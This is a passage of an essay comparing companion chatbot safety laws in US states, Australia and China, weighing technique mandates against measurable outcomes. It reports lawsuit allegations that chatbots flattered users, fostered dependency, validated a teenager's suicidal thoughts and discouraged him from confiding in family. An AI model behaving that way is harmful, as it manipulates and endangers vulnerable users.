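# Should companion chatbot laws mandate techniques or require measurable outcomes?

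## Companion chatbots and the ways a safety rule can be written

A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship with a user over many sessions. People talk to them as friends, confidants, mentors or romantic partners. Some companies sell products for this purpose, including Replika, Nomi, Chai and Character.AI. Many people also use general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for company, sometimes after first using them for help with homework or recipes.

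Since late 2025 many US states and several countries have passed safety rules for companion chatbots, mostly to protect minors. Some rules name a safeguard that the operator (the company or person that makes the chatbot available to users) must install. Others forbid certain kinds of reply or require a documented safety process. Few set a result that anyone measures. Legislators who write chatbot law now have to choose between prescribing a method and prescribing a result, as environmental and product-safety regulators have long had to do.

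### Companion apps and general assistants

Most companion chatbots run on large language models, programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and generate replies to what users type. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes how companies turn such a model into a companion. They retrain it and give it standing instructions so that it keeps a consistent personality, or persona. They add expressions of affection and memory of personal details, and often an avatar, a voice or romantic role-play. General assistants have fewer of these features, but many write in the first person, which encourages users to treat them as people.

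In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI assistants for emotional support, companionship or social conversation (cited in Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026, *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*). In a separate UK survey, two thirds of the adults who had turned to a chatbot for their mental health had used a general assistant rather than a dedicated app. The nonprofit Common Sense Media estimated in 2025 that 52% of teenagers in the United States interact with a companion chatbot at least a few times a month.

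That estimate appears in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), which defines a companion by its use: any AI system that provides companionship counts, whatever its designer intended. California's legal definition comes close to this view. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it covers any system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and can meet a user's social needs, with exceptions for such things as customer service and some video games. ChatGPT can meet a user's social needs, so the law can cover it as well as dedicated companion apps such as Replika. New York's definition is narrower and based on features: the system retains information from earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. A general assistant with a long memory might still qualify. Under either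 definition, a safeguard written for romantic role-play apps can also apply to a general assistant that a teenager uses for algebra.

### The features that worry lawmakers

Four features of companion chatbots come up often. Memory lets a chatbot bring up a breakup that the user mentioned last month. A persona gives the user one stable character to become attached to. Notifications, or "proactive messaging", restart a conversation that the user had left. Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is excessive agreement with users or validation of their actions. In one comparison that Peart and colleagues cite, 11 widely used models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did.

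These concerns extend beyond the specialised apps. In the petition that led to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), lawyers suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT fosters psychological dependency through a combination of persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, insistence on continuing the exchange and round-the-clock availability. Knox and colleagues add that a company may make a chatbot clingy without intending to, by training or tuning it to maximise engagement.

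The same features are also much of what users value. Fraser and colleagues point out that emotional attachment to a chatbot is not in itself pathological, that users typically know they are not talking to a person, and that chatbots often complement human relationships instead of replacing them. Memory in particular can help as well as harm, since a chatbot without it is unlikely to notice distress that a child reveals bit by bit over several weeks.

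### The Setzer and Raine cases

Plaintiffs and researchers allege harms that include dependence on the chatbots, withdrawal from other people, reinforced delusions, and suicide. Two deaths did the most to draw legislators' attention to companion chatbots.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he died by suicide as a result of extensive and deeply intimate interactions with chatbots on the platform, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed her claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed. Lawyers disagree about how much the judge decided. According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), the court treated the app as a "product", while according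 to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, that question stayed open. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, so this case will not produce a finding on whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. Peart and colleagues date the agreement between Character.AI, Google and several families to January 2026. Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer.

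Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, cultivated a psychological dependence in their son, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, according to their law firm, Edelson (2026). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). When Mondaq published its review in early 2026, the court had not ruled on whether OpenAI owed Raine a duty, whether the product was defective or whether it caused his death.

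In February 2026 a San Francisco Superior Court judge ordered that twelve suits against OpenAI, including the one by Raine's parents, be coordinated, and by 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would make it subject to the strict standards of product liability, or a service, as OpenAI argues. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued on 14 October, following a suit from Florida in June. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and they cite sycophancy and the mimicry of human emotion as evidence that it set out to make users dependent.

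Fraser and colleagues call the deaths "sentinel events", meaning that they show plausible ways serious harm could occur but do not establish that companion chatbots cause such harm in general. That assessment seems right. The deaths are a reason to legislate about self-harm, but they do not settle what such a law should require.

### One goal, six rules

Fraser and colleagues sort existing rules by what they target. "Locks and blocks" keep users, especially children, away from harmful content, "relational" measures address unhealthy attachment, and accountability measures make companies answer for their conduct. Rules can also be sorted by what they require, and a rule's category under one scheme does not determine its category under the other. A mandatory break reminder, for example, targets the relationship by requiring a specific feature.

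A legislature that wants to keep a chatbot from encouraging a child to self-harm could write that goal into law in at least six ways.

| Kind of rule | How a legislator might write it |
|---|---|
| Technique mandate | When a minor mentions self-harm, the chatbot must display the number of a crisis line. |
| Output prohibition | An operator must not let its chatbot encourage a minor to self-harm. |
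| Output measure with a threshold | The chatbot may encourage self-harm in no more than 1 in 1,000 test conversations. |
| Effect measure with a limit | Self-harm among an operator's users under 18 must not exceed the rate among comparable minors who do not use the chatbot. |
| Process requirement | An operator must assess the risk that its chatbot encourages minors to self-harm, act on what it finds and keep records. |
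| General duty of care | An operator must take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk to its users. |

A technique mandate specifies which safeguard a company must install; regulatory scholars also call it a design or technology standard. If the rule requires a crisis line number, an inspector can open the app on a test account for a 14-year-old, type a sentence about self-harm and see whether the number appears. This takes minutes and gives a yes-or-no answer. The check does not cover the rest of the chatbot's reply, so an app that displays the number and then goes on agreeing with a child's despair would comply.

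An output prohibition forbids a kind of reply without fixing a test or a threshold. An inspector checks compliance by reading transcripts, which might come from a parent's complaint or a sample supplied by the operator. On a literal reading, one bad reply is a breach, which is a demanding standard for a system that generates replies probabilistically and can answer the same message differently on different days. The word "encourage" also needs interpreting. Focal News reports that Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death when describing the deaths of ancient philosophers. A bare prohibition provides no procedure for deciding whether such a passage counts as encouragement.

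An outcome requirement, or performance standard, sets a measurable result and leaves the method to the company. If the law uses an output measure, the result concerns what the chatbot writes. The inspector then reads a test report and checks who wrote the conversations, who graded the replies and whether the tested version is the one children use. The number of conversations also matters, and 200 clean ones are very little evidence of safety. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000 and the conversations were independent, the chance of *n* clean conversations in a row would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which drops below 5% only when *n* reaches about 3,000.

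Peart and colleagues give an example of an output measure, though theirs concerns missed signs of distress rather than encouragement of self-harm. With three community mental health support workers, they wrote nine scenarios in which a user asks for everyday help over 21 turns and mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The support workers set the standard for an adequate response. When all five signs came in one message, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met the standard in 26 to 59% of conversations. When the signs were spread across the conversation, those four models met it in 3 to 6%, while Claude Opus 5, the best of the six models in the study, met it in 87%. Under a law with a pass mark of 50%, at least one of the four weaker models would have passed the single-message test and none would have passed the other, so much of the law's effect would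 depend on how the test was designed.

An effect measure records what happens to users, so an inspector can rely on health records, surveys and a comparison group without examining the chatbot. The comparison is difficult because unhappy children may be more likely to seek out a companion, and a high rate of self-harm among users could reflect that existing unhappiness rather than the chatbot's effect. Knox and colleagues define harm as being worse off than one would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. Researchers can't observe either alternative for an individual child, and can at best estimate them for groups.

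A process requirement, also called management-based regulation, makes a company assess risks, act on them and keep records. Inspectors review those records, including the risk assessment, the test logs and the minutes of the meeting on whether to delay a release. Sparse records are easy to spot, but thorough ones are harder to judge because a company can document its risks well and still release an unsafe chatbot.

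A general duty of care is an open-ended obligation to avoid unreasonable risk to users. There may be no routine inspection, and a court or regulator judges each case individually, often after something has gone wrong. The evidence could include chat histories, internal warnings and what competitors were doing at the time. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI for negligence already ask judges to reason this way without a special statute, although according to Mondaq, courts had not adopted a generalised duty for AI companies by early 2026. Damages also arrive late, and an operator may be insolvent by then.

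Every wording that singles out minors works only if the operator can tell which users are minors. The methods for establishing or estimating this are called age assurance.

### Two meanings of "outcome"

People who favour "outcome-based" rules for chatbots may mean that the law should limit how often a chatbot writes something harmful, or that it should limit how often children come to harm.

Knox and colleagues' diagram helps to distinguish these kinds of rule. It links causes, such as training a system for engagement, to traits of the companion, and links those traits to harms such as reduced autonomy, poorer human relationships or death. A technique mandate usually applies to the system's design. Output prohibitions and output measures concern the chatbot's behaviour, in the middle of the diagram, and an effect measure concerns the harms at the end. Knox and colleagues explicitly present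 the links as hypotheses for others to test, so a good score on an output measure is evidence of a child's safety only to the extent that the link from behaviour to harm holds.

The two meanings can differ in practice. OpenAI says Adam Raine's chat history contains more than 100 referrals to help. California will require operators to report how often they refer users to crisis services, and that count would suggest the safeguard was working in his conversations, yet he died. The count doesn't show why he died or whether OpenAI was responsible.

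A chatbot's outputs can also be a poor guide to its effects. A child might receive only kind and careful replies for a year and still sleep less and see fewer friends, and this wouldn't be visible in any single transcript. A chatbot that sometimes gives very bad replies might still prevent more self-harm than it contributes to. In a Mental Health UK poll that Peart and colleagues cite, 20% of adults who used chatbots for their mental health said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis, while 9% said it had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. These self-reports can't settle the net effect on adults, let alone children, but they show how a chatbot could fail an output measure and pass an effect measure.

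The choice between techniques and measurable outcomes may not have one answer, because operators control some outcomes more than others. An operator largely controls what its chatbot writes and can test it before release and after every update, so it can act on a numerical limit on bad replies. It has far less control over whether a 14-year-old self-harms, which also depends on family, school, illness and much else, and the evidence may take years to arrive. A legislator could, without contradiction, limit the measured failure rate for replies, set no target for self-harm among users, and still pay for studies of those users to find out whether the failure rate was the right thing to limit.

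## What US state laws require

Five US states passed chatbot laws in 2025, according to *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance. The Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year, though many will not become law and some concern toys or therapy apps. On 1 September 2026, Tobey, Carr and Atleson, three lawyers at the firm DLA Piper, compared the twelve state laws that deal specifically with companion chatbots in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). California and New York have each added a second, more detailed law since then.

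These laws mostly mandate techniques, prohibit certain outputs or require certain processes. None of the published comparisons lists a state that limits how often a chatbot may give a harmful reply or how much harm its users may suffer.

### Notices and crisis referrals

New York's first companion chatbot law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to the Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. Operators must have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm and directing the user to a crisis service. They must also display a notice that the user is not talking to a human, at least once a day and again in chats that run past three hours, according to a New York State Senate summary. Both requirements mandate techniques and cover users of all ages.

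Tobey and colleagues found that all twelve laws contain some version of this pair. The states differ over how often the notice must appear. The intervals in the table come mainly from MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) and the August edition of the Forum's tracker, by Gluck and Fryc (2026). The two sources disagree about Georgia. MultiState lists only a notice every three hours for everyone, while Gluck and Fryc also list an hourly notice for minors.

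| State law | Notice that the chatbot is not human | Other provisions |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 law | Daily and every 3 hours, for everyone | No special rules for minors |
| Rhode Island SB 2195 | Every 3 hours, for everyone | No special rules for minors; crisis protocol also covers violence |
| Iowa SF 2417 | Every 3 hours, for everyone | Extra protections for minors |
| Idaho SB 1297, Nebraska LB 525 | Every 3 hours, for minors | Extra protections for minors |
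| California SB 243 | Every 3 hours, for known minors, with a reminder to take a break | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thinking |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Every 3 hours, for minors, with a reminder to take a break | Clinical best practice for users who remain in crisis |
| Washington HB 2225 | Every 3 hours; hourly for minors | Eight forbidden ways of prolonging an emotional relationship |
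| Connecticut SB 5 | Every 3 hours; hourly for minors | No offering minors a chatbot foreseeably "capable of" listed harms |
| Colorado HB 1263 | Every 3 hours, for everyone | Duty to estimate users' ages |
| Georgia SB 540 | Every 3 hours; hourly for minors | Duty to estimate ages where the risk of sexual content justifies it |
| Hawaii SB 3001 | Hourly, for minors | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thinking |

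None of the comparisons gives a reason to choose three hours over one. If legislators had relied on a measured effect of the notices, neighbouring states such as Oregon and Washington would probably differ less.

The crisis protocols vary more in substance. In Oregon, the chatbot must give a suicidal user contact details and a link for 988, the national crisis line, though it may offer users under 25 a youth line instead. If the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, the operator must have used "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what the chatbot does next. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, points out that the law doesn't define this "additional intervention", so operators can't tell whether they have to do more than supply information. Washington's protocol also covers eating disorders but requires only "reasonable methods" of detection.

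The phrase "evidence-based methods" in Hawaii's law requires evidence behind a method but sets no level of performance. Tobey and colleagues treat Hawaii as the only state besides Oregon with even an indirect reference to clinical practice, but Gluck quotes the same phrase from the laws of California and Oregon. Suppose two operators each use a detection method backed by published research, and one method catches nine in ten suicidal messages while the other catches six in ten. Both operators could fairly claim to comply. To turn the phrase into an outcome requirement, a legislature would have to name a set of test messages and the share that a chatbot must catch.

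### Replies that operators must prevent

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, places few limits on what a chatbot may write. Operators must have a crisis protocol that prevents content about suicide and self-harm, and must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing known minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Washington and Oregon passed their laws within about a week of each other in March 2026, and these regulate much more of how a chatbot relates to a child.

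Washington's law covers eight "manipulative engagement techniques". An operator must try to stop its chatbot from prompting a minor to come back for emotional support, praising the minor excessively to create attachment, or mimicking a romance. The chatbot must not act lonely or hurt when the minor wants to leave, and must not promote isolation from family and friends. The other three techniques are about keeping things from parents, discouraging breaks, and asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. Oregon's list overlaps with this one and adds variable rewards (unpredictable treats or affirmations like those that keep people at slot machines) and false statements about the chatbot's identity, capabilities or training data.

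Nearly all of these are output prohibitions, but they require the operator only to take "reasonable measures" to prevent the reply. Suppose a 13-year-old in Seattle types that she is going to bed, and the chatbot answers that it will be lonely without her. That reply is on Washington's list, but whether the operator broke the law depends on what it had done beforehand to prevent such replies. The chatbot's failure rate would be good evidence of this, since a rate of one goodnight in 100,000 is much easier to defend than one in ten. Courts may well consider measured failure rates, though the statute gives them no figure to compare those rates with.

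Colorado requires operators to take "technically feasible measures" against specified types of explicit sexual content, but only "reasonable measures" against replies that simulate emotional dependence or isolation from real-world support. The first standard seems stricter and, unlike a mandate for a fixed technique, should become stricter as filters improve, without a change in the law. The state's attorney general proposed rules in August to explain how both standards would apply.

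Connecticut has the most unusual provision. It bars operators from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Tobey and colleagues describe the list of interactions as broader than in the other states. It includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

A limit on what a chatbot is capable of saying is much harder to meet than a limit on how often it says it. A patient tester can eventually get almost any language model to write something on such a list, and no number of clean test conversations shows that a chatbot is incapable of a bad reply. The provision, read literally, therefore comes close to banning companion chatbots for minors. It may also penalize operators for testing thoroughly, because finding one bad reply in 50,000 makes that reply foreseeable. A court could avoid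 this result by reading "capable of" to mean something like "prone to", though legislators who meant that could have specified a rate.

### Which users count as minors

Most of these protections depend on what the operator knows about the user's age. SB 243 requires actual knowledge that the user is a minor, so an operator that never asks users their age has few duties towards children. Oregon's law also applies if the operator "has reason to believe" that the user is a minor. Gluck thinks this likely obliges companies to act on signals such as the user's behaviour. Washington's protections apply whenever the chatbot is directed to minors, though the law does not define "directed".

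Colorado and Georgia require operators to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate users' ages, but Georgia limits this duty to cases where the effort is proportionate to the risk that a user reaches features that may generate sexually explicit content. An operator in Georgia whose chatbot reliably refuses sexual requests might not need to estimate anyone's age. This gives operators there a practical reason to improve their chatbots' outputs, even without a numerical target.

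### Adam's Law in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It replaces the parts of SB 243 that dealt with minors. Operators must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong 2026, *Adam's Law*). For apps, the phone's operating system will in most cases send a signal that places the user in one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. An operator that keeps minors out only has to meet the age assurance duty and publish a description of how it does so.

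The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties start on 1 July. The old provisions end in January, so California law seems not to require break reminders for children during the six months in between.

The most specific part of the law, in the text that CalMatters (2026) publishes, is a group of four default settings for children:

- persistent memory of earlier conversations is off;
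- push notifications are off;
- a single continuous session lasts at most one hour;
- total use per day is at most two hours.

Only a parent can change these settings, so they stay as they are if the child's account has no linked parent account. They are clear technique mandates and easy to inspect. But the two-hour daily limit covers only the chatbots "under the operator's control", so a 14-year-old who uses up the time with one company can move to another company's app and start again.

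The rule on memory has two exceptions. The definition of persistent memory excludes information necessary to ensure the child's safety, so a chatbot may still act on something a child revealed last week if the child's safety depends on it. For users of 16 or 17, an operator may leave memory on by default if it has controls that provide "effective guardrails" against the weakening of its safety measures. This second exception is the closest Adam's Law comes to letting a company skip a named technique if it achieves a result, but the law contains no test of whether the guardrails are effective.

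Operators must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen listed kinds of reply. This requirement does not stop a chatbot from giving a child age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying. The table in the next part shows the fourteen kinds beside New York's list.

The third main element is a process requirement. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must write a risk assessment that summarises "the results of any evaluation" of four covered harms: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusion on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The operator must cite the research and public benchmarks (standard tests for comparing chatbots) it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify running no other tests. It must then take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it found.

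No benchmark score keeps a chatbot off the market. An operator could cite a result from the easier, single-message version of the distress test by Peart and colleagues, describe some mitigation and release the chatbot. It could also report the much worse result from the longer conversations and still release the chatbot, provided that its mitigation counted as reasonable. Benchmarks also generally measure a chatbot's outputs rather than the covered harms, which are effects on children.

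By 1 January 2028, and every two years after that, operators must also test their interface with representative samples of children and parents to ensure that people can find and use the safety features. The law requires a record of the design decisions but sets no numerical target, although it could easily have included one, such as 80% of parents finding the time limit within two minutes.

Under Adam's Law, harm to a child matters legally only after it has happened. A child who suffers actual harm because an operator broke the rules on crisis protocols, safeguards, defaults, notices or listed replies can sue for damages, though emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Families cannot use this provision to sue over a poor risk assessment, but public prosecutors can sue over one and seek penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each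 intentional one. From 2029, the larger operators will also need independent audits.

### New York's twelve features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. She said that no company should offer children chatbots that encourage self-harm or pretend "to be their friend or more" (Yanes, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, 2026). The act's final section sets 1 January 2027 as the effective date (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Levy (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026) and LaCasse (*New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*) give the same date. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave the date as 1 June 2027, which the act's text contradicts, and notes that the governor's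 approval memo might change the date.

The law covers far more chatbots than New York's first one did. It applies to any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language, whether or not the system remembers the user or asks about feelings. Chatbots for customer service, research or technical assistance are exempt only if they cannot discuss anything else, so the wording covers general assistants such as ChatGPT. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes companies' attempts to have states write such laws so that key products are not covered.

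An operator may not provide any of twelve "unsafe AI companion features" to a user unless it has checked that the user is not a minor. It can't rely on the user's own word unless the user says they are under 18. Operators that don't want to check ages will have to remove the features for everyone.

Most of the twelve things the law calls features are kinds of chatbot reply. This table lists all twelve next to the fourteen replies and the memory default in Adam's Law.

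| Subject | California: Adam's Law | New York: S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| Being human | Claiming to be sentient, conscious, capable of emotion or human | Suggesting that it is human, alive or feels human emotions; deceiving minors about its mechanical nature |
| Relationship | Romantic interest; claiming to understand the child through a special relationship | Implying a personal or professional relationship or a role of authority; other companionship features that the attorney general may list |
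| Flattery | Praise or flattery out of proportion to the context | Flattery or sycophancy |
| Emotions and opinions | Encouraging reliance on it for emotional support | Unprompted questions or content about the user's emotions; personal opinions or emotional appeals |
| Self-harm and similar dangers | Encouraging self-harm, drug or alcohol use, disordered eating or harm to others | Endorsing, promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug or alcohol abuse |
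| Secrecy | Discouraging the child from telling an adult or professional about health or safety concerns; helping the child evade parental controls or hide use | Encouraging secrecy, self-isolation or not seeking help |
| Prolonging use | Discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often | Optimising engagement at the expense of the safety guardrails |
| Sexual content | Engaging in obscene or abusive material; depicting anyone in it | Sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material |
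| Money | Soliciting gifts or purchases to maintain the relationship; advertising that breaks the law's limits | No equivalent |
| Medicine | Diagnosing or treating the child, unless it is a regulated medical device | No direct equivalent |
| Memory | Off by default; a parent can turn it on | Using health or personal information more than twelve hours old or from an earlier session |

The two lists are similar, but the duties differ. California requires operators to take reasonable measures. New York bans a feature that produces a listed reply "at any point" in an interaction, and the ban doesn't mention the operator's efforts, so on a literal reading a single reply could be a violation. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, but the act doesn't specify whether violations are counted by reply, conversation or user. If each reply counted, a thousand prohibited replies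 would expose an operator to up to $25 million in penalties.

That severity matters because several of the forbidden replies are ordinary. If a 15-year-old asks which of two essay titles is better and the chatbot answers "I prefer the second", that looks like a personal opinion, which the ban covers even when the user asks for one. California forbids praise that is out of proportion, while New York's wording has no such limit and might cover "great question". Gluck, whom Levy interviewed, said the broad wording raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Courts or the attorney general may well settle on a sensible interpretation, but until then a cautious operator will probably make its chatbot stiffer than anyone intended, or exclude minors.

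I would expect child psychiatrists to disagree most about the memory rule, but the statute contains little for them to dispute.

Suppose a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has stopped eating lunch, and on Wednesday that she feels faint. New York's act has no safety exception, so the chatbot may not use Monday's remark on Wednesday. California allows the chatbot to use the remark if her safety depends on it.

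Levy reports that James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called the act "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country". The Business Council of New York State had opposed an earlier version, partly because the state's first chatbot law had been in effect for less than six months and nobody yet knew how well it worked. It is reasonable to want to evaluate one law before passing another, but the objection would be stronger if the first law had included a way to measure how well it worked.

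### A count of the provisions

The wording of six of these laws is accessible enough to sort clause by clause. In the count below, each listed reply counts as one output prohibition, even where the law requires only "reasonable measures". The count excludes definitions, penalties, age checks and separate rules on privacy and advertising.

| Law | Technique mandates | Output prohibitions | Process requirements | Numerical limits on bad replies or harm |
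|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 law | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| California SB 243, as passed | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Washington HB 2225 | 3 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| California, Adam's Law | 10 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| New York S9051B | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 46 | 15 | 0 |

New York's second law totals eleven because its twelfth item is a placeholder that the attorney general can fill by regulation. Its one technique mandate is the limit on memory. The requirements for evidence-based methods and clinical best practice are counted here as process requirements, though they could arguably go in a different column. Splitting the clauses differently would change the first three totals by several points, but the last column would stay at zero. None of the six laws contains a general duty of care either; California's legislators dropped one from Adam's Law before passing it.

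The other states' laws probably don't require measurable outcomes. Gluck and Fryc sort chatbot legislation into 19 categories of provision, from advertising to independent audits. One category covers duties to test a chatbot, but none covers results the chatbot must achieve in the test.

The laws contain many numbers, such as three hours between notices, two hours of use a day and twelve hours of memory, but these are settings for safeguards. An operator can meet them all without knowing how often its chatbot encourages a child to self-harm. Washington, Oregon and California also require operators to publish or report how many crisis referrals they make. No law sets a required number, and it is hard to see how one could, since a high count may mean good detection or many unhappy users.

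### Bills in Congress

Congress has moved more slowly than the states. In August, Gluck and Fryc listed three federal chatbot bills that had advanced. The KIDS Act (HR 7757) had passed the House and would require a notice every three hours that the chatbot is not human. The CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) and the Youth AI Privacy Act (S. 4199) had each passed a Senate committee. The list omits three other federal proposals, the GUARD Act, the CHAT Act and the SAFE BOTS Act, but they may not have stalled, since lawmakers often fold one bill into another. In late October, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

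## What national rules outside the United States require

Regulators in Australia and China can demand a company's safety documents, and both countries' rules for companion chatbots focus largely on such documents. The EU and the UK have so far written few rules specifically for companion chatbots. As in the US states, none of these regimes appears to set a numerical limit on harmful replies or harm to users.

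| Regime | Main kinds of rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, industry code | Process requirement, with age assurance for high-risk services | In force since 9 March 2026 |
| Australia, Digital Duty of Care Act | General duty of care, with process requirements | Passed on 25 November 2026 |
| China, interim measures | Process requirements, output prohibitions and technique mandates; some products banned for minors | In force since 15 July 2026 |
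| EU, AI Act | Technique mandate: tell users that they are dealing with an AI | Adopted in 2024 |
| UK, Online Safety Act | Duties about harmful content, which reach only some chatbots | Extension planned |

### Australia's industry code

Under Australia's Online Safety Act, industry drafts codes of practice and the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, decides whether to register them. Registered codes are enforceable. The main one for companion chatbots is eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), which took effect on 9 March 2026. It covers generative AI services that can produce pornography, high-impact sexually explicit material, self-harm material, high-impact violence material or instructions for violence. The code can cover a chatbot even if its operator doesn't market it as a companion. eSafety's *Schedule 4 Social Media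 Services Core Features Online Safety Code* (2026) applies the same approach to companion chatbots built into social media.

The operator must assess, separately for each kind of material, the risk that Australian children will use the service to generate it. It has to write down its method, have qualified people carry it out and record the reasons for the result. Relevant factors include how many Australian children use the service each month and how its features are likely to change. The operator's duties then depend on the level of risk it finds:

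- **High risk:** the operator must use age assurance and access controls, where feasible and practicable, and test whether they work.
- **Moderate risk:** the operator can either do the same or prevent the chatbot from generating the material, test the model regularly and promptly fix what the tests reveal.
- **Low risk:** none of the code's specific measures for generating such material apply.

An operator can also fall outside this part of the code if its controls make the risk of generating the restricted material "immaterial". This is the closest the code comes to an outcome requirement, because the operator can use any method that achieves the result. But the code gives no figure for an immaterial risk, or for the line between moderate and high. Suppose two chatbots each produce self-harm material in 1 in 2,000 test conversations. One operator might call that a moderate risk and the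 other a low one, and both could support their choice with a well-argued document. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *Phase 2 Online Safety Codes* (2026), describes the codes as making businesses responsible for assessing their risks and justifying their measures.

eSafety can ask an operator with a high or moderate risk for a report containing its risk assessment, the steps it has taken and an explanation of why they are appropriate. The operator has two months to reply, and eSafety can't require more than one report in twelve months. The first can't fall due until a year after the code took effect, which means March 2027 at the earliest.

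The code focuses on content, and its measures for generative AI do not mention flattery, emotional dependence or breaks. A high-risk service must have a place where users can find information about counselling, but unlike New York's first law, the code doesn't require the chatbot to offer it when a child mentions suicide. Fraser and colleagues attribute the focus on content to the Commissioner's remit and to political support in Australia for protecting children from harmful material online. They also point out that the code applies to sites that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face, as well as to operators. These sites must enforce terms that require their customers to comply with the code.

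### Australia's duty of care

Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act, which Parliament passed on 25 November 2026, is much broader. It requires online services, including AI chatbots, to act to prevent foreseeable harms, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The government's earlier draft described this as a duty to take "reasonable steps", as the law firm Mallesons explains in *Digital Duty of Care*. Providers must also write a risk assessment every year (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*).

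In October, Australia's House of Representatives added a clause on chatbots to the bill. It targets behaviour that "simulates emotional intimacy" and also encourages a child to depend on the chatbot rather than on other people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). Both conditions must hold, so an affectionate reply alone would not be enough, whereas New York's second law can apply to a single reply. The Australian wording is closer to the harm that worries people, but it would be harder for an inspector to check from transcripts. The government later made a deal with the Greens to get the bill through the Senate, and reports of the final vote do not mention this clause, so its wording may have changed.

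That deal raised the maximum penalty from A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that people harmed by a platform's design should also be able to sue, and that low-risk small businesses are exempt. The US ambassador, David Brat, objected that combining "vaguely defined" harms with such large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech. The chatbot clause is vague about when dependence begins to replace human relationships. A company risking up to 5% of its revenue would want to know how eSafety or a court will draw that line. The opposition has promised to repeal the Act if it wins the 2028 election.

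### China's draft and final measures

China's cyberspace regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services on 27 December 2025. The final measures came out on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* translates the final text and compares it with the draft.

| Subject | Draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
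| Scope | Human-like AI that interacts emotionally with users | Only "continuous" emotional interaction; work, study and customer-service tools excluded |
| Users in extreme situations | A human must take over | The operator must intervene as necessary and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
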